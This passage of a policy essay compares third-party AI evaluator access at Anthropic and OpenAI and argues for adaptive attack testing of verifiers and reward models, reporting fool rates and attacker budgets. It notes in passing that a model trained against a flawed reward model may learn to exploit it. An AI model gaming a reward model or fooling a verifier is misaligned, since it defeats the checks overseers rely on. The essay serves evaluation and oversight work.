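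| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator may disclose about this |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, employee-like | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | How removals affect the conclusions |
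| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and internal tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions |

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

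OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access does not amount to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and cannot read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

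The first published results show how much a company can withhold even under the broader terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The evaluators listed which important evidence they could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was a qualified endorsement. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

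An agreement to test a verifier could specify in advance which entries can't be removed from the report, such as the fool rate, the number of problems, and the attacker's budget and level of access. These reveal little about how to repeat an attack. The entry identifying the tested version also needs this protection, because companies may fix flaws before the report appears. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time for such fixes among OpenAI's principles. A fix is useful, but it makes the reported attacks static attacks on the new version, whose fool rate against adaptive attackers is still unknown.

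It also matters when a verifier is tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for risks that arise during its development. The same applies to a reward model, because by the time outsiders test it, a model trained against it may already have learned to exploit its flaws.

### Objections

Strong adaptive tests are expensive, and few developers can recruit 500 human attackers as Nasr and colleagues did. A small team can still publish an honest result if it states its budget and claims soundness only against attacks within that budget. It can also save later testers time by releasing its code and model. Carlini and colleagues recall that in one re-test of image defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them. They also advise against running many nearly identical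 attacks, so a team with little money should choose a few different ones and tune them carefully.

Published attacks can help attackers. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) recommends disclosing test procedures in public scientific studies, but advises against it in some other settings. A developer can publish rates and budgets but give the attacks only to trusted reviewers. Other researchers then cannot reproduce the result, so independent reviewers become more important. Secrecy also gives limited protection, since someone else may find the same attack.

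Developers need fixed benchmarks to compare verifiers and to notice when an update makes one worse. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. But a fixed set of attacks favors verifiers whose developers have trained against it. Testers can instead adapt the attacks to each verifier while keeping the problems, the completeness level and the attacker's budget the same. The comparison then depends partly on the testers' skill, so they should put equal effort into attacking every verifier and include the fixed set of attacks as a minimum.

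No list of attacks is complete, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge about their own. They add that random tests are a poor substitute. A million of them have only about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. An attack from an incomplete list can still refute a claim of soundness, and the next tester can start from that list. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, and thought re-tests would remain valuable even if every developer followed their advice.
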